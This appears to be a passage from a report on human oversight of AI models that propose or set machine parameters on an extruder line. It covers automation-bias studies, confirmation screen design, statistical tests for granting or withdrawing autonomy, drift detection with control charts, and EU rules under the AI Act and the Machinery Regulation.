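### Approval and veto in the cockpit

Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent", because the automation can't act until the pilot agrees. In "management by exception", the automation can act on its own, and the pilot steps in only to stop it.

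Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots catch problems when automation needs their approval to act. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could have refused, but they often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

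The pilots were particularly poor at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction wrongly, and were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected. An extruder operator who has seen the pressure fall might expect a higher screw speed, find it on the screen and confirm, without noticing that the same proposal also cools two zones. Olson and Sarter attributed the pilots' difficulties to poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

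*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) adds details from a simulator study Olson completed in 1999, which is probably the same experiment. When a system loaded instructions into the aircraft's computers automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were then less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. Once the aircraft began to climb, some tried to work out what was wrong with the autopilot. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

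The experiment tested approval only, so it doesn't show whether pilots would have done better or worse with a veto. For *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred approval or a veto. The pilots strongly favoured approval, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards letting the automation act first when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little.

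That shift makes sense for unimportant tasks. It is riskier when time is short, because a veto lets through every action the pilot doesn't check. These are also the pilots' preferences, not measures of their performance, and 78.2 per cent of them said automation had surprised them at some point.

### What an operator needs in order to refuse

A confirmation is a real check when the operator has information the model lacks, such as that the granulate is wet, and knows the model lacks it. Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes didn't account for where a storm was heading. Pilots often followed its suggestions even when they were risky.

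Operators also need time. With 200 proposals in a shift, one arrives every 2.4 minutes, in addition to the operator's other work. In research that Olson reviews, people under time pressure used less information, or used it more superficially, and tended to stick to one strategy, and the quickest strategy for an operator is just to press "confirm".

More experience doesn't always make people better at noticing automation errors. In Olson's study, the pilots least likely to notice them had between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft. He suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training but didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. If the same is true of machine operators, a plant should test how well they recognise bad settings a year or two after training, when people tend to assume they are competent.

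The right to refuse a setting does little good if operators are penalized for using it. A supervisor reviewing the attentive operator's shift will find ten unnecessary refusals and fewer than two useful ones. If the supervisor complains about the ten, or if the operator's bonus depends on output, the operator will learn to accept. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes some overreliance on AI to the usual incentives, and an alternative incentive scheme significantly reduced it in an experiment with 180 participants. A plant could begin by not counting a refusal against an operator who gave a sensible reason, whatever the outcome.

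Finally, the machine needs a safe way to run while the operator decides. It can keep its current settings as long as the pressure stays in range. If the pressure might leave that range within a minute, the operator has to approve a change hastily or risk a bad product. Engineers should decide beforehand what the system does in that case, such as returning to a setting known to be stable or stopping the line.

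Asking a second person to confirm may not be an adequate substitute for these conditions. Olson reports that a second crew member catches relatively few errors because both crew members understand the situation in a similar way. Two operators looking at the same screen would have this problem, but a process engineer who checks the proposal against the material's data sheet might not.

### Making people think before they confirm

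Some researchers try to interrupt routine approval with screen designs they call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online.

Participants saw pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the pictures, suggested replacements and explained them. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs made them do one of the following:

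- give their own answer first, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change it;
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- click a button if they wanted to see it.

The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

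When the AI was wrong, people gave more than three times as many correct answers if the design forced them to think. But they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI, and across all questions the forcing designs were no better than the ordinary ones. The experiment supports making people pause, but the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so it doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a 30-second wait.

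People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance on wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding mental work did significantly better with these designs on the complete answer, which included the replacement, improving from 2 to 11 per cent correct.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that interrupting people too much can overload them and make them perform worse. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

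The information on the screen can matter as much as the pause. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed the AI more selectively when the screen showed its confidence in each suggestion or displayed questions about its reasoning. Showing the AI's past performance helped less, and people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. An accurate banner showing that the model has been right 99 per cent of the time may still discourage an operator from checking the current proposal.

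In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on one question in four, so people were often reminded to be careful. A factory operator who sees two harmful proposals among 200 gets far fewer reminders, and may come to treat the forced pause as routine too. The operator also couldn't write down a setting before each of 200 proposals. A plant could ask for this on one proposal in 20, chosen at random, and on every unusually large change, which would be about ten times a shift.

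A plant might also insert test proposals that engineers know to be bad, and block them if the operator accepts. This would show how many bad proposals operators catch, which is almost impossible to learn from two real ones per shift. The tests would have to look as plausible as the model's real mistakes, or operators would seem better at catching bad proposals than they are.

### A confirmation screen for the extruder

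Suppose the melt pressure is falling and the model proposes to change two of the eight parameters. The main part of the screen could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Now | Proposed | Permitted or acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screw speed** | 48 rpm | 52 rpm | 40 to 60 rpm |
| **Zone 3 temperature** | 203 °C | 200 °C | 190 to 210 °C |
| **Melt pressure** | 147 bar, falling | 156 bar predicted, probably 152 to 160 | 145 to 165 bar |

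The screen shows current values next to the proposed ones to help prevent mistakes like the pilots' "descent" to a higher altitude. An operator who sees only "200 °C" may not know whether the zone will get hotter or cooler. The screen also lists every parameter that would change and states that the other six stay as they are, so that an extra change isn't hidden in a long list of numbers.

The operator should see the uncertainty next to the prediction. If the probable range were 140 to 172 bar, it would extend beyond the acceptable range on both sides, giving the operator reason to refuse even though the middle value looked good. Seeing the permitted range for a setting also helps, because a proposal right at the limit may come from a search that has pushed the setting as far as it can go.

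Below the table, the screen gives a short reason: "Pressure has fallen 6 bar since the new batch started. Higher speed has the largest effect." It should also list the important conditions the model does not measure, so the operator knows what to check.

The operator needs to be able to confirm the proposed values, refuse them or enter different ones, with no option selected in advance. Refusing should take no more effort than confirming, so the screen can offer a few common reasons for refusing that the operator can tap, including "not sure". The proposal expires after five minutes, or sooner if the pressure moves by more than 3 bar.

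After a confirmation, the screen shows the predicted and measured pressure together and keeps an undo button available. Undo restores 48 rpm and 203 °C within the usual rate limits. It should also pause the model, which might otherwise propose the same change a minute later. Olson cites a survey in which more than three-quarters of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, not taking manual control. After an undo, the screw changes speed quickly, but the zone needs time to warm up, and the strip made in between may be scrap.

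### Approving a range in advance

Even with a good screen, an operator doesn't have time to study 200 proposals. The plant can instead ask for one decision that covers many small changes. At the start of a run, for example, the operator approves a screw speed between 46 and 54 rpm and a zone 3 temperature between 198 and 206 °C. The model may adjust both settings within these ranges without asking (level 4), but must request approval for anything outside them (level 3).

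Suppose 180 of the 200 proposals fall inside the range. The operator then reviews 20 in a shift, about one every 24 minutes, and with more time for each might stop 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The result depends on where the harmful proposals are:

- If only one in ten of them falls inside the range, about 0.4 harmful settings pass in a shift. That equals the attentive operator's result with a tenth of the reviews, and the plant loses about one good setting instead of ten.
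- If half of them fall inside, 1.1 pass. That is worse than an operator who stays attentive through all 200 proposals, but better than one whose attention has fallen.

Approving a range of settings in advance stops more harmful proposals than the inattentive operator does, as long as no more than about two-thirds of those proposals fall inside the range. A narrow range around settings that have already made good product should easily meet this condition, but a range as wide as the operating limits probably would not.

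Olson's advice for cockpits also supports this. Because people are poor at noticing when they should intervene, he recommends procedures that help them find errors while they are instructing the automation. Approving a range is one such instruction. The operator can decide calmly, before anything has gone wrong, and a process engineer can help.

The disadvantage is that the operator decides before knowing what will happen. If a fan belt breaks an hour later, the approval still covers the next change, even though the operator would have refused it. The approval should therefore end automatically when the product or batch changes, a sensor fails or the pressure leaves its acceptable range, and the operator should be able to withdraw it at any time.

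Engineers also have to limit how far settings can move from the approved starting point, not just the size of each change, because ten permitted steps of 2 °C can add up to 20 °C. The range must also exclude bad combinations of individually permitted settings. If operators approve the same range every morning without looking at it, they are still pressing a button out of routine, just at the start of the shift. Leaving the fields empty so that operators have to enter the limits each time would make this less likely and add perhaps a minute per run.

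## How much evidence justifies moving up or down a level?

Operators who approve a range of settings in advance have to trust the model within that range, and dropping confirmation altogether requires even more trust. Heider and colleagues' condition of "maturity" is too vague to determine how much evidence is enough, but a plant can replace it with a separate test for each level, because different things can go wrong at each.

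### A test for each level

At level 1, the model only predicts, so the plant has to know the model's prediction error. The data scientist should measure it on runs made after those in the training data. If the training runs are from January to June, the test runs should be from July to September. A random sample of old runs would understate the error, because runs from the same batch of granulate would end up in both the training data and the test.

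The model's error means little by itself, so the plant should compare it with the error from assuming that the pressure will stay where it is. On the extruder, a typical error of 2 bar looks small beside an acceptable range of 145 to 165 bar, but if the pressure rarely moves by more than 2 bar, an operator could do as well with that simple assumption. The plant should also check the uncertainty shown on the screen. If the pressure should fall within the displayed range 95 per cent of the time, about 95 of the next 100 measurements should do so.

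Many models would not reach this second check. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) write in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that AI systems typically give predictions without a meaningful measure of confidence. They add that models trained on one production line often perform worse on another, so each line needs its own test.

Level 2 depends on what happens when operators carry out the suggestions. For a fair comparison, the plant could hide the suggestions during half of its batches, chosen at random. Suppose the scrap rate varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A common rule of thumb for the number of batches in each group is

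batches = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one-point reduction in scrap, the plant needs 36 batches with suggestions and 36 without. For a half-point reduction, it needs 144 of each. Comparing this year's scrap with last year's would be quicker, but the plant might credit the model with a reduction that better granulate caused.

For level 3, the plant needs to know how many of the model's proposals would be harmful if operators accepted them all, because operators may stop paying attention. Engineers should write down what counts as harmful before the trial begins. On the extruder, a harmful proposal might be any setting that takes the pressure outside its acceptable range for more than two minutes. Otherwise, people will argue about every doubtful case afterwards, and those who want the project to succeed will tend to excuse it.

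Level 4 also requires evidence of how the model behaves when a sensor or the network fails. Engineers can freeze a pressure reading, make a temperature sensor drift by a degree an hour, or cut the network connection. They then record how far the pressure goes outside its range, how long it takes to return, how often the model reverses its changes, and whether control passes to the operator as planned.

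etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor") describes a test at the Swedish research institute RISE in which AI agents supervised a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents had to diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the agents detected the fault, and the simulated wood was damaged without any alarm going off.

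The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. RISE is now working on sensor descriptions for agents, covering what each sensor measures, where it sits and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The descriptions should help an agent recognise absurd readings, but they will probably help less with a sensor that drifts slowly from one reasonable value to another.

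### Shadow tests, simulators and staged trials

A shadow test, which only records the model's proposals, is cheap and safe. It shows how often the model proposes settings outside the operating limits, whether its proposals change erratically, and what the model proposes when a real sensor fails.

A shadow test leaves the quality of the proposed settings unknown, and it also can't show how the model responds to its own changes. Suppose the pressure is low at 10:00 and the model proposes raising the screw speed from 48 to 52 revolutions per minute. The operator can't see the proposal and leaves the speed alone. The pressure stays low, so the model repeats the proposal every five minutes, and by 11:00 the log contains 13 copies of what might have been a single change. Anyone who counted them as 13 successes would greatly overstate the evidence, and still couldn't tell from the log whether the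 model overcorrects.

A simulator does respond to the model, and engineers can test hundreds of disturbances in a day, including some they would never risk on a real machine. But a simulator includes only the faults somebody thought to program, and it can also be wrong about ordinary operation, as one was in Darmstadt. A bad result in a good simulator is a strong reason to reject a model, but a good result justifies only a trial on the machine.

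In a staged trial, the model controls a real machine within tight limits, perhaps for one product on one line. ENEOS Materials began with a single distillation column, and Aramco extended AI control section by section. A staged trial gives the best evidence of the three, but only about the conditions in the trial. Five good weeks with white edge band in March are weak evidence of how the model will perform with a different granulate in August. During a trial, engineers also stand by and operators watch closely, which they may not do on a night shift a year later.

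### Why a high acceptance rate is weak evidence

The share of proposals that operators accept, which the software usually logs, can mislead managers who use it to decide when to give the model more authority, because operators who check less carefully may accept more. In the earlier example of 200 proposals in a shift, the attentive operator accepted about 94 per cent, while the operator who accepted nearly everything reached 99 per cent and let through more harmful settings. A rule that moved the model up a level at 95 per cent would have promoted it only under the careless operator.

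The rate also leaves out the refused proposals, whose results nobody saw.

### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a plant wants to be confident that no more than one proposal in 1,000 is harmful. If the true rate is *p* and the proposals are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful ones in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

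(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To get a bound of 0.1 per cent, the plant needs about 3,000 proposals without a harmful one. At three shifts a day, that takes five days on a line with 200 proposals a shift and 200 days on a line with five.

The slower line may not need such a strict bound. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would have one harmful setting every 200 shifts, and the faster line would have one every five. If the plant wants to limit harm per shift, 15 clean shifts give both lines the same bound of 3/15, or one harmful setting every five shifts. The choice of bound depends on what one harmful setting costs, which may be more on the slower line if each change there is larger.

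Good models can fail this test too. A model that makes one harmful proposal in 5,000 has a fifth of the failure rate the plant allows, but only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 proposals without a failure. If the plant allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials to establish the same bound, and this model would pass about three times in four. The plant has to choose the rule beforehand, because if it restarts the count after every failure, even a bad model will eventually pass.

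#### When failures come together

The 3/*n* formula assumes that proposals are independent tests, which is rarely true in a factory. A wet batch of granulate or a faulty sensor can make every proposal wrong for hours. The 3,000 proposals from 15 shifts might cover only ten batches. If none of the ten caused trouble, the plant can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 26 per cent of batches would cause trouble. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, it would need 59 batches without trouble.

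Statisticians can make a rough correction by calculating how many independent trials the data are worth:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of proposals in each cluster, such as a shift, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 proposals a shift and a correlation of only 0.05, 3,000 proposals are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. With five proposals a shift and the same correlation, they are equivalent to 2,500, and the bound is 0.12 per cent.

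So the slow line's 600 shifts are much better evidence than the fast line's 15, even though both produced the same number of proposals. A plant should set a minimum number of batches and material changes for the trial, and include a summer and a winter if the weather affects the process.

#### Counting the refused proposals

Suppose operators carry out 2,850 of 3,000 proposals at level 2 without harm and refuse the other 150. In the worst case, all 150 would have done harm, 5 per cent of the total. A process engineer could pick 60 of the refused proposals at random and try them under supervision. If none did harm, the plant could be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5 per cent of the refused proposals would have done harm, or 0.25 per cent of all proposals.

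That alone is more than twice the target of 0.1 per cent, before adding the remaining uncertainty about accepted proposals. The engineer will also reasonably decline to try refused proposals that look dangerous, and should count those as harmful. A plant that wants a strict bound therefore has to find out what was wrong with most of the refused proposals. Refusals because the operator was busy or the proposal had expired are easier to deal with, provided the software records the reason.

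### Detecting drift with a control chart

A model can drift even after it has passed its trial. A control chart helps to detect drift by tracking a measurement over time and raising an alarm when the changes are larger than chance would normally produce.

On the extruder, the plant can subtract the predicted pressure from the measured pressure after every change. Suppose these errors averaged zero during the trial, with a standard deviation of 2 bar. A simple chart would raise an alarm whenever a single error exceeded 6 bar in either direction. Such a chart works for sudden faults but can take a long time to detect a small, lasting shift.

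A cumulative sum chart adds up the errors instead. After each change, the software calculates

new total = old total + error − 1

and replaces any negative result with zero. Subtracting 1 bar each time stops ordinary errors from building up. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10 bar, and a second total does the same for errors in the other direction. Suppose a new batch of granulate makes the pressure higher than the model predicts:

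| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (bar) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Running total (bar) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

The cumulative chart raises an alarm after the sixth change, although none of the errors would have set off the simple chart. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the cumulative chart detects a lasting shift of 2 bar after about 10 changes on average, compared with 44 for the simple chart.

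The cumulative chart also gives a false alarm about once in 465 changes. That is fine on a line with five changes a shift, but at 200 changes a shift it happens every two or three shifts, and operators would soon ignore the chart. On that busier line, raising the threshold to 16 bar cuts false alarms to about one in 48 shifts, and the chart still detects the 2-bar shift after about 16 changes.

The chart may miss a faulty pressure sensor if the model uses the same reading to make its prediction, because the predicted and measured values can drift together and keep the error small. The plant therefore needs some measurements that don't depend on that sensor.

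Vogl, Cornelius and Jia, writing in the measurement section of the roadmap by Lee and colleagues, recommend regularly comparing a model's estimates with traceable measurements, which are linked to a recognised standard through calibration. They also suggest taking an extra measurement whenever the model's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The plant would measure heavily while the model was new and could measure less as the model learned the particular machine. Chip plants already use defect estimates to choose which wafers to inspect further.

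On the edge-band line, an operator could cut a piece of strip and measure its thickness when the model is uncertain. The plant should also keep some checks at fixed times, because checks triggered only by uncertainty would miss cases where the model is confident but wrong.

### When to step down

Moving down should take less evidence than moving up. If a plant returns to level 2 unnecessarily, it mostly loses some of the operators' time, while staying at level 4 with a bad model can produce scrap. Some events justify a lower level even before any error appears. For the extruder at level 4, the plant might write down rules like these:

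| Event | What the plant does | What it needs before moving back up |
|---|---|---|
| New material or supplier | Returns to level 2 for products made with it | Good results over several batches |
| Replaced sensor | Returns to level 3 for settings that depend on it | A comparison with an independent measurement |
| Retrained model | Keeps the old version running and tests the new one in shadow mode | A staged trial of the new version |
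| Control-chart alarm | Lets operators choose the settings and marks predictions as doubtful | A known cause and accurate predictions again |
| Missing or frozen reading | Holds the last safe settings and calls the operator | A repaired sensor and a check of its readings |

Overrides are another signal. At level 3, if operators normally refuse 5 per cent of 200 proposals a shift, they refuse 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Twenty refusals in a shift would be unlikely by chance, so the plant should return to level 2 while a process engineer reads the operators' reasons. At level 4 operators have no proposals to refuse, so the plant can count how often they take over or undo a change. It shouldn't treat a fall in either number as a reason to move up, since operators may have stopped checking.

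Retraining needs particular care because people usually assume it improves the model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that continued learning undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. New data can also shift a model towards common situations and away from rare ones that still matter. A retrained extruder model might have a lower average error but perform worse on the occasional wet batch.

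To see which earlier results it can keep, the plant can run the old and new versions on the same logged situations and compare their proposals. The earlier results remain useful evidence where the two versions agree, but the plant needs new trials where they differ, and it should look first at the rare situations.

A line that keeps switching between levels would confuse its operators. The plant can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of good batches before each return to a higher level. Moving down a level helps only if the operators have kept in practice.

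### What standards and test bodies offer

TechTarget lists qualification standards among the barriers to industrial AI. No published standard seems to specify how many trials a model needs before it may set an extruder's temperature. The most developed work concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as an interlock on a screw drive, working correctly.

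The 2024 document from ISO/IEC, the two main international standards organisations, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. An extruder with AI-chosen settings and a conventional interlock falls into the second category. The document notes that mature functional-safety standards don't yet deal with AI and that some forbid it. As the certification company Nemko explains, the document offers guidance rather than requirements.

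Functional safety is mainly about harm to people, property and the environment, so the plant needs separate evidence about quality.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to make the guidance firmer. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The British standards body, BSI, says the scope hasn't changed from the original document. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

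The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has listed the roadmap on its website since July 2026, but it isn't a NIST plan for the industry. Researchers at the University of Maryland edited it, and NIST's page names only Vogl, Cornelius and Jia, who wrote the measurement section. Two of the three work at NIST. The roadmap sets out research goals, not thresholds for giving AI more authority. Its chapter on reliability says that current practice often lacks ways to assess how dependable an AI model is across different operating conditions, and calls for continuous validation, monitoring and fallback mechanisms.

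NIST may produce something more practical. It held its *AI for Manufacturing Workshop* (2026) in May to help define measures of whether an AI system is fit for its purpose and of how well people and AI work together, and planned to publish a report. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that NIST is also working with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to set up a centre for AI in manufacturing that will develop technology evaluations.

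Olle Penttinen of the Swedish research institute RISE compares validating an AI model to calibrating a measuring instrument. A calibration certificate gives the range in which an instrument is accurate, and a model's test record should likewise list the products, materials and sensors it covers. The comparison is limited because an instrument only has to report a value correctly, while a model at level 4 also changes the process it measures. RISE's kiln simulation comes closer to testing the effect of those changes. A plant with a simulator could run a similar test by making one sensor drift and checking whether the model or anyone at the plant detects it.

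## What the law requires and who answers for a bad setting

Like the technical standards, the law doesn't specify how many trials are required before moving up a level. Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A model that affects only product quality usually isn't in that class, even at level 4, because the classification depends on whether a failure could hurt someone.

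### When an AI system in a machine is high-risk

The Act sets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

An AI system counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, like a camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. It also counts if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the maker intended. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this definition. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or quality control no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

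A quality adviser that proposes screw speeds on REHAU's extruder is not a safety component if its maker doesn't intend it to protect anyone, its mistakes cause only scrap, and an independent interlock stops the screw when the pressure becomes dangerous. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't treat purely financial loss as endangerment. Moving the adviser to level 4 wouldn't change its classification, provided that the interlock covers every dangerous state the model could cause.

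The plant and the supplier must still take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI, although under the Omnibus they needn't guarantee any particular level. If operators ask for settings through a chatbot, as with IM-Chat, the supplier must also make sure the operators know it is an AI.

The answer is less clear for a model that could wreck the extruder's screw without hurting anyone. The definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but the new rule that brings dangerous optimisers back into scope mentions only health and safety.

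Suppose the AI sets the barrel temperature on an injection-moulding machine that a worker loads by hand. The plastic is acetal, which gives off formaldehyde when it overheats. The AI's purpose is still to make better parts. But under the Commission's draft, an AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance for efficiency is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, the temperature model is a safety component if a wrong output could expose the worker to formaldehyde.

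If a separate cut-off switches off the heaters before the plastic decomposes, the maker can argue that a failure of the model endangers nobody. That argument is weaker if the maker relies on a confirmation button instead, because the Commission counts incorrect outputs and drift as failures, and operators can't be relied on to catch them.

The second condition depends on the type of machine. EU machinery law lists the types that need stricter assessment, including plastics-moulding machines with manual loading or unloading, but not extruders. Makers of these moulding machines may assess them without an outside body if they apply harmonised standards (European standards the EU has officially recognised). Under the Commission's draft, the machines still meet the condition. The same temperature model could therefore be high-risk on such a moulding machine but not on an extruder, unless it performed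 a safety function on the extruder.

The definition is settled law, but the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation. The Commission published them in May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the definition. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### What human oversight means in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that developed it, to make effective human oversight possible. For machine settings, its demands would look like this:

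| What the overseer must be able to do | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | Compare predictions with measurements | Check the proposal before confirming | See what the model changed and how the process responded |
| Stay aware of automation bias | While using predictions or suggestions | While confirming | While supervising |
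| Interpret the output correctly | Know how uncertain a prediction is | Know everything the proposal would change | Know what the model is responding to |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Enter other values | Refuse, or undo afterwards | Take over and restore earlier settings |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Stop using the advice | Keep the current settings | Switch to a fallback or stop the line |

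Article 14 doesn't require a person to confirm every change. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain uses of biometric identification. A level 4 system could therefore comply if its supervisor understood it and could stop it safely, while a level 3 system might not if operators couldn't interpret its proposals.

The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, a plant that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Its operators shouldn't have to phone to ask whether they may stop the AI, as operators at Yokkaichi did.

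The warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, as systems at levels 1 to 3 do. The provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, not show that they catch a given share of bad proposals. Awareness may not be enough, since training alone didn't prevent errors from this bias in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. According to the commentary, the awareness requirement will also probably be hard to enforce.

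### The timetable, and the exception for machinery

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply that August. These are the dates that matter to a factory:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of the older directive |
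| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery |

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists the harmonised standard on quality management as published and the rest as still in development. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on the standards.

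A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change, so a plant that retrains its model every few months should settle this with its supplier.

The Omnibus also stops the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act, so high-risk AI in machines will still be subject to human oversight. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties, not removing them. It adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

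The provisions that the Commission must carry over don't include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires those using high-risk AI to assign competent overseers and inform workers. The Machinery Regulation applies mainly to those who make and sell machines. On a plain reading, a plant using high-risk AI in a machine would therefore not have these duties, though it would still have its duties under workplace safety law.

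The AI Act still applies directly to pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A chemical plant may therefore have to follow Article 14 of the Act for an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, while a moulding plant follows the version in the machinery rules.

### Machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy. These rules apply from January 2027, more than a year before the requirements the Commission has to add.

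If a safety function depends on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, the maker needs an outside assessment, even if it applies harmonised standards. For any machine designed to evolve, the maker must assess the hazards that could arise from the intended evolution after sale. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be correctable at all times. The system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

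Under the rule most relevant to machine settings, the maker fixes the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if that could lead to a hazardous situation. An AI may therefore look for a better screw speed, but it may not override the pressure limit at which the interlock cuts the drive. The rule doesn't cover product quality, so a model that chooses safe settings complies even if they produce scrap.

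The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning from each batch clearly fits the term. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that was trained on data and then frozen before delivery, as many quality models are.

A plant that adds AI to an existing machine can also take on the maker's duties. This happens if the maker didn't foresee the change and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs, for example, new protective devices that alter its safety controls. AI that only displays advice on a separate screen is unlikely to have this effect, but a level 4 connection might if it can drive the machine into states its interlocks weren't designed for.

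### Medicines as the strict case

In most factories, a setting that only affects quality is the manufacturer's decision. In drug manufacturing, poor quality can harm patients, so regulators supervise quality too. Manufacturers follow the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), and in July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, the guide's first annex on AI.

The annex was still a draft in late 2026. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, found no adopted version in August. It also notes that the binding duties come from EU legislation, while the guide explains how to meet them. According to Scilife, another vendor, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of the year.

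The draft covers models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it accepts only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). A frozen rule-based model like Heider's could qualify to propose settings for a tablet press, but IM-Chat's generator could not, because it starts from random noise. Large language models could help only with non-critical tasks, and qualified staff would have to make sure the output was suitable.

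This restriction may not last. Many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and wanted rules based on risk. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the ban and arranged a workshop with outside experts for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

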